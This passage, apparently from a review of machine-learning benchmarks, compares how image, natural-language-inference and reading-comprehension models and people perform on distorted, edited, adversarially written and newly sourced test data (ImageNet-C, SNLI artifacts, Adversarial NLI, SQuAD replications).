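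The mCE compares a model's errors on distorted images with AlexNet's, not with the model's own errors on clear images. Suppose AlexNet gets 75% of the foggy images wrong. Model A errs on 25% of clear images and 50% of foggy ones, while model B errs on 15% and 45%. Their corruption errors for fog are 67 and 60, so B looks more robust, even though fog raised its error rate by 30 points and A's by only 25. The mCE also doesn't account for human performance, so a distortion that hides the object from everyone counts as much as one that people barely notice.

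Computed distortions may also be a poor guide to the real world, as the weak correlations in Taori and colleagues' testbed suggest. To make the changes more realistic, Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025) used an image generator in *CNS-Bench* to add 14 kinds of weather and style changes to ImageNet objects, at five strengths. The ranking of the more than 40 classifiers they tested changed with both the kind and the strength of the shift, so a single average can hide which model performs better in, say, heavy snow.

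But generated images can also be mislabelled, because a strong change can erase the object. Dünkel and colleagues use an automatic filter to remove these images. On a sample that people had labelled, it removed 88% of the failed images and 12% of the good ones.

### People and models on the same distorted images

Noise and blur also make objects harder for people to recognize. In 2018, Geirhos and colleagues compared people and networks on distorted images. According to Borji's summary of the study, people coped better than networks with low contrast, added noise and "eidolon" distortions, which scramble an image's local structure.

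Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues repeated the comparison on a larger scale in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021). They tested 90 people in a darkened laboratory and recorded 85,120 answers. Of the 17 sets of images, twelve varied the strength or kind of a distortion. The other five consisted of sketches, silhouettes, edge drawings, photographs in the style of paintings, and "cue conflict" images, which combine the shape of one object with the texture of another.

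Each image appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern to limit further processing in the brain. The person then chose one of 16 broad categories, such as dog, chair or airplane. The team tested 52 models on the same images and converted their answers from ImageNet's 1,000 categories to the 16. Because people only had to choose "dog" and not the breed, this comparison avoids the main human weakness on ImageNet.

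The best models were now more accurate than people on 12 of the 17 sets, including those with noise, low contrast and rotation. People were still ahead on sketches, silhouettes, edge drawings, cue conflict images and low-pass images, which are blurred until only coarse structure remains. Standard networks trained on ImageNet alone were still weaker. The models that matched or beat people had mostly been trained on larger collections of 14 million to 940 million images.

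The short exposure limits what these results show about human ability. Shankar and colleagues' participants took a median of 26 seconds per image, more than a hundred times as long as Geirhos and colleagues showed each image. Geirhos and colleagues chose the short exposure for a fair comparison with networks that process an image in a single pass, and they say that people might do better with more time.

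#### Whether they fail on the same images

Geirhos and colleagues also measured error consistency, meaning how far two observers fail on the same images. Suppose a person and a model are each right on 95% of the images. If their errors were independent, they would both be right or both be wrong on

0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 90.5%

of the images. Raw agreement of 90% would thus sound impressive and mean nothing. Error consistency subtracts the expected agreement:

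error consistency = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Error consistency is 1 if a person and a model fail on exactly the same images and 0 if they agree no more than expected by chance. If the person and the model in the example never failed on the same image, their observed agreement would be 90% and their error consistency about −0.05.

By this measure, people resembled each other and most models resembled each other, even when the models had very different designs. On the five sets where people were ahead, more accurate models made mistakes more like those of people. Accuracy had no such link to humanlike mistakes on the 12 sets where the best models beat people. Some models trained on very large datasets came close to human patterns of error on sketches.

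#### Scaling distortion by human difficulty

One problem with averaging over such tests is that the same setting on two distortions can mean very different things to a viewer. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, reused the human answers from 2021 and put all the distortions on one scale, based on how much they lowered human accuracy. For each condition, meaning one distortion at one strength, they computed

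Δ = (mean logit accuracy on distorted images − mean logit accuracy on undistorted images) / (standard deviation on undistorted images)

For illustration, suppose the mean logit is 3 on undistorted images (about 95% correct), with a standard deviation of 0.5, and falls to 1 under heavy blur (about 73%). Then Δ = (1 − 3) / 0.5 = −4. A noise level with the same Δ is equally hard for people, even if it looks very different from blur.

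People's accuracy differed significantly from the undistorted baseline in 58 of the 65 conditions, and in 11 it was not reliably better than guessing. On distorted images, then, humans often do drop comparably, contrary to the third step of the argument. Xu and colleagues leave out the hardest conditions when they compare errors, because agreement between observers who are all guessing is meaningless.

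In the remaining conditions, no model agreed with people as well as people agreed with each other. The models that came closest varied with the difficulty, though vision-language models, which learn from images together with text, did well throughout. Convolutional networks made more humanlike errors than vision transformers under mild distortion and less humanlike ones under strong distortion. Greater accuracy did not always mean more humanlike errors, since the transformers were often more accurate in the easiest conditions. The human data come from only four people per condition and are not independent of the 2021 study.

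### The test sets compared

ImageNet-A has the largest drop and the strongest selection, while on many computed distortions people lose accuracy as well.

| Test set | Kind of shift | Low score built into the selection? | Models | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ObjectNet: staged photographs in random views | Natural | No | 40 to 45 points below ImageNet; a gap of at least 15 after cropping | About 95% in a pilot study with an easier task |
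| ImageNet-A: photographs that ResNet-50 got wrong | Natural, with adversarial filtering | Yes | 90% or more on ordinary images of the same categories; 2.2% (DenseNet-121) to 28.2% (DeiT-base) here | About 90%, by the makers' own estimate |
| ImageNet-R: cartoons, sculptures, toys and other renditions | Natural | No | Altered training images cut errors by more than 10 points | – |
| ImageNet-Sketch: sketches | Natural | No | Less accurate than people in the laboratory | More accurate than models at 200 milliseconds per image |
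| ImageNet-C: 15 computed distortions | Constructed | No, but the makers set the strength | Errors measured relative to AlexNet | Also lose accuracy on similar distortions |
| 17 laboratory sets from Geirhos and colleagues | Mostly constructed | No, but the researchers set the strength | Best models ahead on 12 sets | Ahead on 5 sets, with errors that differ from the models' |

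## SNLI: answers given away by wording, and tests that remove the clue

Unlike in ImageNet, crowdworkers wrote half of every SNLI test item, and their habits left clues to the label in the wording. When researchers tested SNLI models on pairs where these clues are missing or misleading, most lost about 15 to 35 points. Few of these studies measured how well people do on the new pairs.

### How the workers' habits show

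Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, looked for words that are unusually common under one label. Their measure was pointwise mutual information:

PMI(word, label) = log( p(word, label) / (p(word) × p(label)) )

The result is zero if a word and a label occur together only as often as chance would predict, and it rises as the word becomes concentrated under that label. All three labels turned out to have typical words:

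| Label | Typical words in the hypothesis | Likely habit |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | "animal", "instrument", "outdoors", "least" (as in "at least") | Replacing a specific word or an exact number with a vaguer one |
| Neutral | "tall", "sad", "favorite", "because" | Adding a plausible detail or a reason |
| Contradiction | "nobody", "no", "sleeping", "cat" | Denying the premise, or naming something that rules it out |

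"Cat" is probably on the list because so many of the photographs show dogs. Some of the workers' other habits may come from SNLI's instructions. The sample sentence for entailment, "There are animals outdoors", contains two of the words most typical of that label, and the sample for neutral gives a purpose ("to catch a stick"), as many of their neutral sentences do.

Hypothesis length is also a clue. The median neutral hypothesis has nine words, while 60% of entailed ones have seven or fewer, perhaps because workers often made them by deleting words from the caption.

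In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018), Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues used a simpler measure, the share of a word's occurrences that fall under a given label. "Nobody" appeared 52 times in the hypotheses they counted, always in a contradiction. "Sleeping" appeared 108 times, and 88% of those were contradictions. Most captions describe people doing something, so a worker who needs a false sentence can write that they are sleeping.

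### Classifiers that see only the hypothesis

A classifier can combine hundreds of weak clues, even though no single word is common enough to give away many answers. Gururangan and colleagues trained one on the hypotheses alone. It treats a sentence as an unordered collection of words and word pairs, and it got 67.0% of the SNLI test set right, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. Poliak and colleagues reached 69.0% with a neural network.

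Some of this could be legitimate use of knowledge about the world. In another dataset, Poliak and colleagues' classifier correctly labelled experts as sentient and a campaign as not. But such knowledge gives no reason to label a sentence false because somebody in it is asleep.

Poliak and colleagues ran the same test on ten inference datasets and did better than always guessing the most common label on six of them. The gain was largest on SNLI, at 35 points. It was about 20 points on MultiNLI, where workers also wrote hypotheses to fit a given label. There was no gain on SICK, whose makers built its 9,840 pairs largely by applying rules to captions.

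These results show that clues exist, but not how much full models depend on them. To find out, Gururangan and colleagues split the test set into an "easy" part, which their classifier got right, and a "hard" part, which it got wrong. They then tested three full models, all trained on both sentences:

| Model | Whole test set | Easy part | Hard part |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAM | 84.7% | 92.4% | 69.4% |
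| ESIM | 85.8% | 92.6% | 71.3% |
| DIIN | 86.5% | 93.4% | 72.7% |

Each model's accuracy on the hard pairs is about 14 or 15 points below its overall accuracy. DIIN's error rate is roughly four times as high on hard pairs as on easy ones. Gururangan and colleagues conclude that such models rely heavily on the clues and that earlier work had overestimated their ability.

But the models were clearly using the premise too. The clues had led the classifier to the wrong answer on every hard pair, so a model that used the hypothesis in exactly the same way would score zero on those pairs, whereas these models scored about 70%. Because the clues in the hard pairs are misleading rather than absent, a model's accuracy without any clues would probably lie between its hard and easy scores.

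The hard part is also a filtered set and, like the filtered ImageNet sets, may have collected bad labels. A third of Lalor and colleagues' workers disagreed with the gold label for the pair about the boy and the balloon. Such a pair ends up in the hard part if a classifier learns the usual answer for sentences like these and the vote that set the gold label happened to go the other way. People might therefore also score lower on the hard part, but Gururangan and colleagues did not test them. None of the three models had reached SNLI's human baseline of 89.0%.

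Deleting the easy pairs from the training data doesn't get rid of the clues either. If every contradiction containing "no" is deleted, the remaining hypotheses with "no" are all neutral or entailed, so the word becomes a clue to those labels. Many easy pairs are also good examples of inference, such as concluding that there is an animal because there is a dog.

### Changing one word

*Breaking NLI Systems with Sentences that Require Simple Lexical Inferences* (Glockner, Shwartz and Goldberg, 2018) introduced a test that people, unusually, found easier than SNLI. The researchers took premises from SNLI's training set and made each hypothesis by replacing one word or short phrase. A synonym or a more general word gives an entailment, so "very unhappy" follows from "very sad". A word that excludes the original gives a contradiction, as when a man holds an electric guitar instead of a saxophone.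 Every replacement word also appears in SNLI's training data, so unfamiliar vocabulary does not explain why models found the test difficult.

Three crowdworkers checked each pair. The researchers discarded a pair if any worker called the new sentence incorrect or ungrammatical, which left 8,193 pairs.

| | SNLI test set | New pairs | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposable Attention | 84.7% | 51.9% | −32.8 |
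| Residual-Stacked-Encoder | 86.0% | 62.2% | −23.8 |
| ESIM | 87.9% | 65.6% | −22.3 |
| KIM | 88.6% | 83.5% | −5.1 |
| People (estimate) | 87.7% | 94.1% | +6.4 |

Glockner and colleagues estimated human performance on both sets by the same method. Their estimate for SNLI was 87.7%, which ESIM and KIM slightly exceeded, although both models scored below the usual human estimate of 89.0%. People scored six points higher on the new pairs than on SNLI, while ESIM scored 22 points lower, so the new pairs can't have been harder in general.

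The human gain may be partly due to the procedure, since workers answered simple yes-or-no questions (such as whether the two sentences describe the same event) and the researchers had removed doubtful pairs. Even if people had only matched their SNLI score, they would have been 22 points ahead of ESIM.

ESIM's errors suggest that it learned which words exclude each other largely one word pair at a time. It got 96% of the sentence pairs with swapped colours right, 25% of those with swapped countries and 3% of those with swapped planets. SNLI has many contradictions in which one colour replaces another, and hardly any about planets. When the training data contained no contradiction with the same two words, ESIM was right 40% of the time. Its accuracy was 71% with one to four such examples and 98.5% with a hundred or more.

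These models start from word embeddings, lists of numbers that place words used in similar contexts close together. "Mexico" and "Peru" get similar numbers because people write similar sentences about them, so a model can easily treat the words as similar in meaning. The Decomposable Attention model got 46% of contradictions right when the two words' embeddings were moderately similar, and only 20% when they were nearly identical.

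KIM is a version of ESIM that also uses information from WordNet about how words are related. Its small drop suggests that missing word knowledge was the main problem on this test. But KIM also had some advantage, because Glockner and colleagues took some of their antonyms from WordNet. A program that looked up the two swapped words in WordNet and ignored the rest of the sentence scored 85.8%, better than any of the neural networks.

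As its makers point out, the test is unbalanced. Of the 8,193 pairs, 7,164 are contradictions, so answering "contradiction" every time would score 87.4%. ESIM got 99.7% of the synonym pairs right, probably because it treated near-identical wording as a sign of entailment, which is correct for synonyms but wrong for most of this test.

### Other inference datasets

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2018), in *Testing the Generalization Power of Neural Network Models Across NLI Benchmarks*, trained six models on one inference dataset and tested them on others. Nobody had designed these other datasets to trip up SNLI models. MultiNLI has 433,000 pairs in ten genres of written and spoken English, including fiction and telephone calls, and its makers used nearly the same instructions as SNLI's. BERT was the best of the six:

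| BERT trained on | Tested on SNLI | Tested on MultiNLI | Tested on SICK |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 90.4% | 75.5% | 56.9% |
| MultiNLI | 80.4% | 84.0% | 55.0% |

BERT scored 90.4% on SNLI, above the human baseline. Its score was 14.9 points lower on MultiNLI, while the other five models dropped by between 24 and 30 points. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis did not test people on MultiNLI or the third dataset in their study.

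Part of the 14.9-point drop arises because MultiNLI is a harder test for BERT. Even a BERT trained on MultiNLI scores only 84.0% on it, 6.4 points below the score of an SNLI-trained BERT on SNLI. The remaining 8.5 points come from training on SNLI instead of MultiNLI. For a BERT trained on MultiNLI and tested on SNLI, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis report a drop of only 3.6 points, from 84.0% on MultiNLI to 80.4% on SNLI. That understates the problem, because a BERT trained on SNLI scores ten points higher on the same SNLI pairs. Those ten points could come from the clues or from familiarity with the language of captions, and the experiment can't separate the two.

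#### When the labels mean different things

The SICK result looks much worse. BERT did no better than a program that always gives the most common label, which makes up 56.9% of SICK's test pairs according to Poliak and colleagues.

But SICK uses a different rule for contradiction, one closer to strict logic. SNLI's workers assumed that both sentences describe the same scene. Bowman and colleagues acknowledged that this assumption leads to odd results if applied consistently. For instance, a sentence about Ruth Bader Ginsburg's appointment to the Supreme Court would contradict one about having a sandwich for lunch. In one SICK pair, the first sentence describes a child running over fallen leaves and the second describes a child lying on a gravel road covered with dead leaves. The correct label in SICK is neutral, since there may be two children. BERT answered "contradiction", the answer that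 fits its SNLI training, and this counts as an error on SICK.

Other answers are wrong under either rule. Given the premise that no one is typing, BERT answered "neutral" to the hypothesis that someone is typing on a keyboard. Given the premise that a man is being knocked off a horse, it answered "contradiction" to the hypothesis that someone is falling off a horse. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis list examples of both kinds but didn't count them, so it is unclear how much of the 33.5-point drop comes from the model's failures and how much from the change of definition. The MultiNLI result is better evidence because the definitions there are almost the same.

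### Small edits that change the answer

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, asked crowdworkers to edit SNLI pairs so that a different label became correct, without making unnecessary changes. The edited pairs kept SNLI's labelling rule and its kind of sentence. For example, one premise describes an older man with glasses, and the hypothesis "The man has no glasses" contradicts it. A worker changed the hypothesis to "The man wears glasses", which the premise entails. In a separate task, workers edited the premise and left the hypothesis unchanged.

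For each original pair, the researchers collected edits that changed its label to each of the other two. Three other workers checked every edited pair, and the researchers settled the cases where these workers disagreed. They discarded about 9% of the data, leaving 1,600 edited test pairs.

Editing the premise is especially hard on a model that relies on clues in the hypothesis. Suppose such a model looks at nothing else and gets 69% of the original pairs right. Its answer stays the same when the premise changes, so for those 69% it will be wrong on both edited versions. For the other 31% its answer was wrong originally, and it will match one of the two new labels. Its accuracy on the edited pairs would be

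0.69 × 0 + 0.31 × 1/2 ≈ 16%,

which is far worse than guessing. Kaushik and colleagues did find that their hypothesis-only network, which got 69% on the originals, fell below the level of blind guessing on the edited data.

BERT, trained on the original pairs, scored more than 30 points lower when the premise had been edited. Another result in the study came from a model that scored 90.4% on the original pairs, above the human baseline, but 74.3% with edited hypotheses and 54.3% with edited premises. A plausible reason for the difference is that workers who rewrite a hypothesis tend to leave the usual clues to its new label, while an old hypothesis with a new premise still carries the clues to its old label. Like the models tested on the "hard" subset, this model still scored much higher than it could have by using the clues alone.

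Kaushik and colleagues didn't report a separate human score, but the checkers agreed with the labels that remained, and they judged the pairs by SNLI's own definitions. Undetected disagreement would have to be very common to explain a 36-point drop. Training on the original and edited pairs together improved BERT considerably on all the test sets, but the same training left the hypothesis-only network little better than guessing.

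### Pairs written to fool a model

In *Adversarial NLI* (2019), Nie, Williams and colleagues gave crowdworkers a short passage and a label, and asked them to write a hypothesis that fit the label but that the model would misclassify. Workers saw the model's answer at once and could try again, up to five times in the first round and ten in later rounds. Other people then checked the hypotheses the model had misclassified, and at least two of them had to agree with the label.

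There were three rounds, and before each new one the team trained a stronger model, partly on data from the earlier rounds. BERT was the opponent in round 1, and groups of models based on RoBERTa, a successor of BERT, were the opponents in rounds 2 and 3. In one pair from round 2, the passage defines melee weapons as weapons for hand-to-hand combat, in contrast with ranged weapons. The hypothesis is that melee weapons are good for both ranged and hand-to-hand combat. The model wrongly labeled this an entailment.

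The two models below had trained only on SNLI and MultiNLI:

| Model | SNLI | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | All rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 91.3% | 0.0% | 28.9% | 28.8% | 19.8% |
| RoBERTa | 92.6% | 47.6% | 25.4% | 22.1% | 31.1% |

BERT and RoBERTa had both passed the human baseline on SNLI, but overall both scored below the 33% expected from guessing. Much of this comes from how the test was built. BERT scored 0% in round 1 because the test contains only pairs that BERT got wrong. In the later rounds, RoBERTa did worse than BERT, although it is the stronger model on SNLI, because the workers had written those pairs to fool other RoBERTa models.

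RoBERTa's score fell from 92.6% on SNLI to 47.6% in round 1. This is the most informative result in the table, because the workers hadn't seen RoBERTa's answers. However, RoBERTa is closely related to the model whose answers they did see, and the round 1 passages differ from SNLI's captions. They come from Wikipedia and have 250 to 600 characters, while SNLI's premises average 14 words.

The workers' success rate gives some idea of how often the models fail. In round 1, 18% of everything they wrote led to a confirmed mistake by BERT, and in later rounds the figure was 8% to 9%. Most attempts to fool the models therefore failed, and the test set consists of the ones that succeeded.

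Nie and colleagues then added the new data to RoBERTa's training set. Its accuracy across the three rounds rose from 31.1% to 53.7%, while its SNLI score stayed at 92.6%. The SNLI score did not reflect the difference between the two versions, which is a more general reason to doubt what a high SNLI score measures than the low scores on the new data.

The team reserved some workers for the test set only. On their pairs, the retrained RoBERTa scored 49.7%, four points below its overall score, so it had evidently still learned something about how the other workers write. The team kept a pair only if people agreed with its label, which means their agreement can't serve as a human baseline.

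### Word overlap, and people on shifted language tasks

*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) presented HANS, a test set often cited alongside these studies. It tests whether a model assumes that a hypothesis follows from a premise because it uses the same words. For example, the premise might be "The judge was thanked by the lawyer" and the hypothesis "The judge thanked the lawyer". Every word of the hypothesis is in the premise, but the hypothesis reverses who thanked whom, so it doesn't follow.

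HANS bears on SNLI only by analogy, because McCoy and colleagues tested models that had trained on MultiNLI. The analogy is reasonable, though. Gururangan and colleagues found that 8.8% of SNLI's entailed hypotheses consist entirely of words from the premise, against 0.2% of the others, and that MultiNLI is similar. Since the three labels are about equally common, a model that answers "entailment" whenever all the words overlap would be right in

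8.8 / (8.8 + 0.2 + 0.2) ≈ 96%

of the SNLI pairs where the rule applies. It applies to only about 3% of all pairs. A model could therefore follow the rule blindly and lose almost nothing on SNLI, and then fail on pairs like the one about the judge.

*GLUE-X*, by Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), includes HANS among 15 new datasets for eight language tasks from GLUE. It reports scores for both people and 19 fine-tuned models. The annotators held a degree in English or a doctorate from an English-speaking country. They read instructions and a few examples from the original dataset, then labelled 1,000 items from each new one, so they faced the same change from original to new data as the models.

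On average, people's scores fell from 87.1% on the original data to 80.1% on the new data. ELECTRA-large, the best model, fell about twice as many points, from 89.2% to 74.6%. It scored two points above people on the original data but more than five points below them on the new data.

Elsewhere in the paper, Yang and colleagues give the new human average as 81.3%. The two versions of this average use different human scores on three of the tasks, and the paper describes those scores as still under adjustment. On the task that includes HANS, people scored either 86.5% or 83.5%, against 81.5% for the best model, but these scores also cover a set of science questions. The annotators labelled only the new datasets, and the 87.1% appears to be GLUE's published human average. If so, the old and new averages come from different people.

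One task, judging whether a sentence is grammatical, accounts for 2.6 of the 5.5 points between people and ELECTRA-large in the overall average. People scored 59.0 on it and ELECTRA-large scored 37.9, on a correlation scale where 100 is perfect. Yang and colleagues made the new test for this task from multiple-choice questions in school English exams, using the wrong choices as ungrammatical sentences. One of these is the reply "Yes, there isn't". An exam can also mark a choice wrong because it makes no sense in context, so the new task is not quite the same as the original.

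Models trained on MultiNLI were tested on SNLI, SICK and MultiNLI genres that were not in their training data. Human annotators averaged 84.1% and the best model 77.6%. The annotators had seen only MultiNLI's examples, so SICK's stricter rule for contradiction presumably lowered their scores too. The 6.5-point gap is therefore a fairer measure of the models' weakness than the models' raw drop in accuracy.

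### Strong models without people, and people without strong models

For SNLI itself, the studies that tested the strongest models did not test people, and the one with human scores on both sets used weaker models:

| New data | Score on SNLI | Score on the new data | Above 89.0% on SNLI? | People tested on the new data? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Hard" part of SNLI | 84.7% to 86.5% | 69.4% to 72.7% | No | No |
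| One word changed | 84.7% to 88.6% | 51.9% to 83.5% | No, but two models passed the lower estimate of 87.7% | Yes, 94.1% |
| MultiNLI | 90.4% (BERT) | 75.5% | Yes | No |
| SICK | 90.4% (BERT) | 56.9% | Yes | No |
| Edited premises | 90.4% | 54.3% | Yes | Only to check labels |
| Adversarial NLI | 92.6% (RoBERTa) | 31.1% | Yes | Only to check labels |

Disagreement among annotators is a serious objection to the results on the hard part of SNLI's test set and on SICK, where disputed labels or different definitions of the labels could explain much of the drop. It is a much weaker objection to the results on edited premises and changed words, because other people confirmed those labels under SNLI's rules.

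SNLI does not appear to have a replication test set comparable to ImageNetV2, so it is hard to say how much of a model's SNLI score comes from adaptive overfitting.

MultiNLI offers a partial substitute. It has ten genres, all collected in the same way, but only five appear in the training data. In Nie and colleagues' results, BERT scored 86.7% on familiar genres and 86.4% on unfamiliar ones, and RoBERTa scored 90.8% and 90.6%. The models' accuracy barely fell on new kinds of text when the procedure for writing hypotheses stayed the same. But Gururangan and colleagues' hypothesis-only classifier also did nearly as well on unfamiliar genres (52.3%) as on familiar ones (53.9%). The procedure had produced similar clues in the new genres, so a faithful replication of SNLI might show hardly any drop and still not reveal whether a model depends on those clues.

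## SQuAD: new source texts and misleading added sentences

For SQuAD, unlike SNLI, researchers have built a replication test set and tested the same people on old and new data. Models did almost as well on new Wikipedia passages as on the original ones, but their scores fell far more than people's did on Reddit posts and product reviews. Critics most often cite a result from an older test, which added misleading sentences to SQuAD's passages.

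### Four new test sets

Miller and colleagues collected between 7,900 and 10,100 questions for each of four sources. The new Wikipedia set uses 48 articles from the same list of 10,000 as the original, in their versions from mid-2016, when SQuAD came out. The other passages come from New York Times articles from 2015, Reddit posts from January 2016 and Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products.

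The team had the original code and paid the original wage, adjusted for inflation. But it hired Mechanical Turk workers directly, because the platform that SQuAD's makers had used to reach them no longer existed. Each worker also wrote questions about at most five paragraphs instead of a whole article.

The table gives average drops in F1 points. The middle column covers the 20 leaderboard models that scored above the human baseline of 91.2, with averages calculated from the paper's full results. The people tested were three of the paper's authors.

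| New source | All models | 20 models above 91.2 | People | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 1.5 | 2.2 | 2.7 | 0.92 |
| New York Times | 3.8 | 3.2 | 0.1 | 1.02 |
| Reddit | 14.0 | 11.4 | 2.9 | 1.19 |
| Amazon | 17.4 | 11.9 | 3.0 | 1.36 |

Writers usually quote the average losses for all models, which include many weak systems from 2016 and 2017. The models relevant to the claim of superhuman scores lost less, about 11 or 12 points on Reddit posts and Amazon reviews.

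The slope is the number of points gained on the new set for each extra point on SQuAD, so a slope above 1 means the drop shrinks as models improve. A standard version of BiDAF lost 21.0 points on the reviews, while XLNet-123, a variant of XLNet, lost 9.2.

As with ImageNet, this does not show that the newer models are more robust. On the probit scale, the slope is 0.95 for Amazon and between 0.83 and 0.89 for the other three test sets, so the stronger models lost slightly more by that measure.

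### New Wikipedia passages and overfitting

Researchers had competed on SQuAD's leaderboard for almost four years when Miller and colleagues ran their tests. Models' scores on the old and new Wikipedia test sets still fell along an almost straight line, with the original scores accounting for 99% of the variation in the new ones. Adaptive overfitting would have made the line flatten among the highest-scoring models.

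Another check is to compare scores on SQuAD's development and test sets. The development set's answers are public, and researchers constantly use it to choose between versions of a model, while the test questions have always been hidden. Scores on the two sets still match closely, with a slope of 0.97. Only three models are outliers, and their teams had trained them on the development questions.

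The slope of 0.92 is slightly less than 1, which is consistent with mild overfitting. XLNet, the best model on the original test, lost 2.7 points on the new Wikipedia set, while BiDAF lost 0.7. However, the three people also lost 2.7 points, and they had not been chosen for their scores on the original test. On exact match, XLNet and the people both lost 5.7 points.

A small change in how the workers marked their answers would explain these equal losses better than overfitting would. It would also explain why exact match, which is stricter about where an answer starts and ends, fell by more than F1. The human figures are uncertain by more than a point in either direction, so the close agreement is partly chance, but it still leaves little of the models' loss to attribute to overfitting.

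### Models above the human baseline on the other sources

The next table shows F1 scores for nine of the 20 models, with the range for all 20. Most of them are versions of BERT.

| | SQuAD | New Wikipedia | New York Times | Reddit | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XLNet | 95.1 | 92.3 | 84.4 | 79.0 | 81.7 |
| XLNet-123 | 94.9 | 92.2 | 92.8 | 84.9 | 85.7 |
| SpanBERT | 94.6 | 92.3 | 92.4 | 85.4 | 84.8 |
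| BERT+WWM+MT | 94.4 | 91.8 | 89.4 | 83.0 | 81.6 |
| Tuned BERT-1seq Large | 93.3 | 91.0 | 90.8 | 82.2 | 82.5 |
| InfoWord (large) | 93.1 | 91.0 | 91.1 | 82.5 | 81.5 |
| BERT-Large Baseline | 92.7 | 90.8 | 90.6 | 81.2 | 80.8 |
| EL-BERT | 91.8 | 89.6 | 88.5 | 78.2 | 77.2 |
| Original BERT Large | 91.3 | 89.6 | 88.6 | 80.7 | 79.4 |
| All 20, lowest to highest | 91.3–95.1 | 89.2–92.3 | 84.4–92.9 | 78.2–85.4 | 77.2–87.2 |
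| People (average of three) | 95.1 | 92.4 | 95.0 | 92.2 | 92.1 |

On Reddit posts and Amazon reviews, all of these models scored well below the people. The best score on the reviews, 87.2, came from a version of XLNet-123 also trained on SQuAD's development questions. Excluding that version, the best score was 85.7, more than six points below the people's average.

The new Wikipedia set is a better baseline for this comparison than the original set, because the same pool of workers produced all four new sets. Relative to that baseline, people lost only about 0.2 points on Reddit and 0.3 on Amazon, while the 20 models lost between nine and ten points on each. Almost all of the human drop therefore seems to come from the new round of data collection, and most of the models' drop from the kind of text.

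The 20 models lost about another point on average from the new Wikipedia set to the New York Times set, while the people gained 2.6 points.

XLNet did unusually badly on the newspaper articles. Its F1 fell by 10.7 points and its exact match fell from 89.9 to 50.9, which took it from first place to 102nd by exact match. XLNet-123 lost only 3.7 points of exact match. XLNet still got 84.4 F1, so it had mostly found the right part of the passage but marked different boundaries. The researchers suspected unusual punctuation characters in the articles, but the drop remained after they converted these to standard ones. Such a large drop was specific to XLNet, so testing only the leaderboard's best model would have wrongly suggested that newspaper text is very hard for SQuAD models in general.

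These results come close to supporting the argument about superhuman models, since the study tested the same people and models on every dataset. But the best models only matched these well-practised people on the original Wikipedia data, and fell about ten points behind them on reviews. Miller and colleagues report no comparable crowdworker score for the new sets, though it would be surprising if ordinary workers, who write reviews and posts themselves, lost ten points there.

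### Whether the new questions are harder

The questions written for the new passages might simply have been harder. Miller and colleagues tested this with three measures of difficulty that SQuAD's creators had used: the type of answer, how differently the question and passage are phrased, and the kind of reasoning required.

For each measure, they worked out how a model would score if only the mix of questions had changed. Suppose a model scores 90 when the answer is a name and 70 when it is a longer phrase. If names make up three quarters of the answers in the old set and half in the new one, its score should fall from 85 to 80 for that reason alone.

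Differences in answer types and phrasing explain only a small part of the drop in scores. On Reddit, the mix of answer types predicts a loss of two to three points and the difference in phrasing predicts a loss of 1.9, but models lost 14.0 points. Differences in the kinds of reasoning required explain almost none of the drop. In samples of 192 questions per set, 17% of both the Amazon and the New York Times questions required combining several sentences, compared with 9% in SQuAD. Models still did well on the New York Times questions.

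The calculation assumes that a model does equally well on each type of question whatever the text. That assumption must fail on Reddit and Amazon, where models apparently do worse on questions of the same type. Miller and colleagues could not explain why. In both samples, about a fifth of the questions needed general knowledge to connect their wording with the passage's, compared with 8% in SQuAD, so unfamiliar vocabulary may be part of the reason.

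Bad reference answers explain little of the drop here, though they were a serious problem in some of the ImageNet sets. The team reviewed 1,839 Amazon questions on which the workers had disagreed and removed 46 questions and 282 answers, which changed the models' average score by less than 0.1 points. Models lost less on questions where all the workers had given the same answer, so some of the drop comes from questions on which people's answers vary. But the three readers answered those questions too and still scored 92.

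### Training on several datasets

SQuAD's passages all come from Wikipedia, so training on more varied data might help models handle other sources. Miller and colleagues tested five models from a 2019 competition in which teams trained on six question-answering datasets, including SQuAD. The best, Delphi, scored 94.7 on SQuAD, about the same as SpanBERT. It beat SpanBERT by about three points on both Reddit (88.0) and Amazon (87.7), but still scored more than four points below humans.

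Varied training data evidently helped Delphi, but other entries trained on varied data gained little from it. One scored 93.4 on SQuAD, 84.0 on Reddit and 82.9 on Amazon. A BERT model trained only on SQuAD had nearly the same SQuAD score and got 82.2 on Reddit and 82.5 on Amazon.

Several earlier studies had tested SQuAD models on datasets built by other teams. In *Learning and Evaluating General Linguistic Intelligence*, Yogatama, de Masson d'Autume and colleagues (2019) asked whether a model had solved the task or only the dataset. They tested their best SQuAD models on four other question-answering datasets, after removing questions without an answer. The models did badly until they were trained on examples from the new datasets.

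In *MultiQA* (2019), Talmor and Berant compared ten datasets and also found that models overfit to the one they were trained on. Their BERT-based model transferred 21.2% better on average than DocQA, an older system without BERT's large-scale pretraining. Transfer also depended on how similar the datasets were. For DROP, where many questions involve quantities, the best training set was HotpotQA, because both require several steps of reasoning. *What do Models Learn from Question Answering Datasets?* (Sen and Saffari, 2020) extended this work by adding unanswerable questions to every dataset and examining how much a model's success depends on words shared by the question and the passage.

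These experiments show that a SQuAD model is not a general question-answering system, but they can't show how much of the loss comes from unfamiliar text. As Miller and colleagues point out, the datasets also differ in how workers wrote the questions, who those workers were and what interface they used. Any of these differences can lower a score by itself. If another dataset's answers are full phrases, for instance, a model that has learned SQuAD's short answers will lose points even when it finds the right answer.

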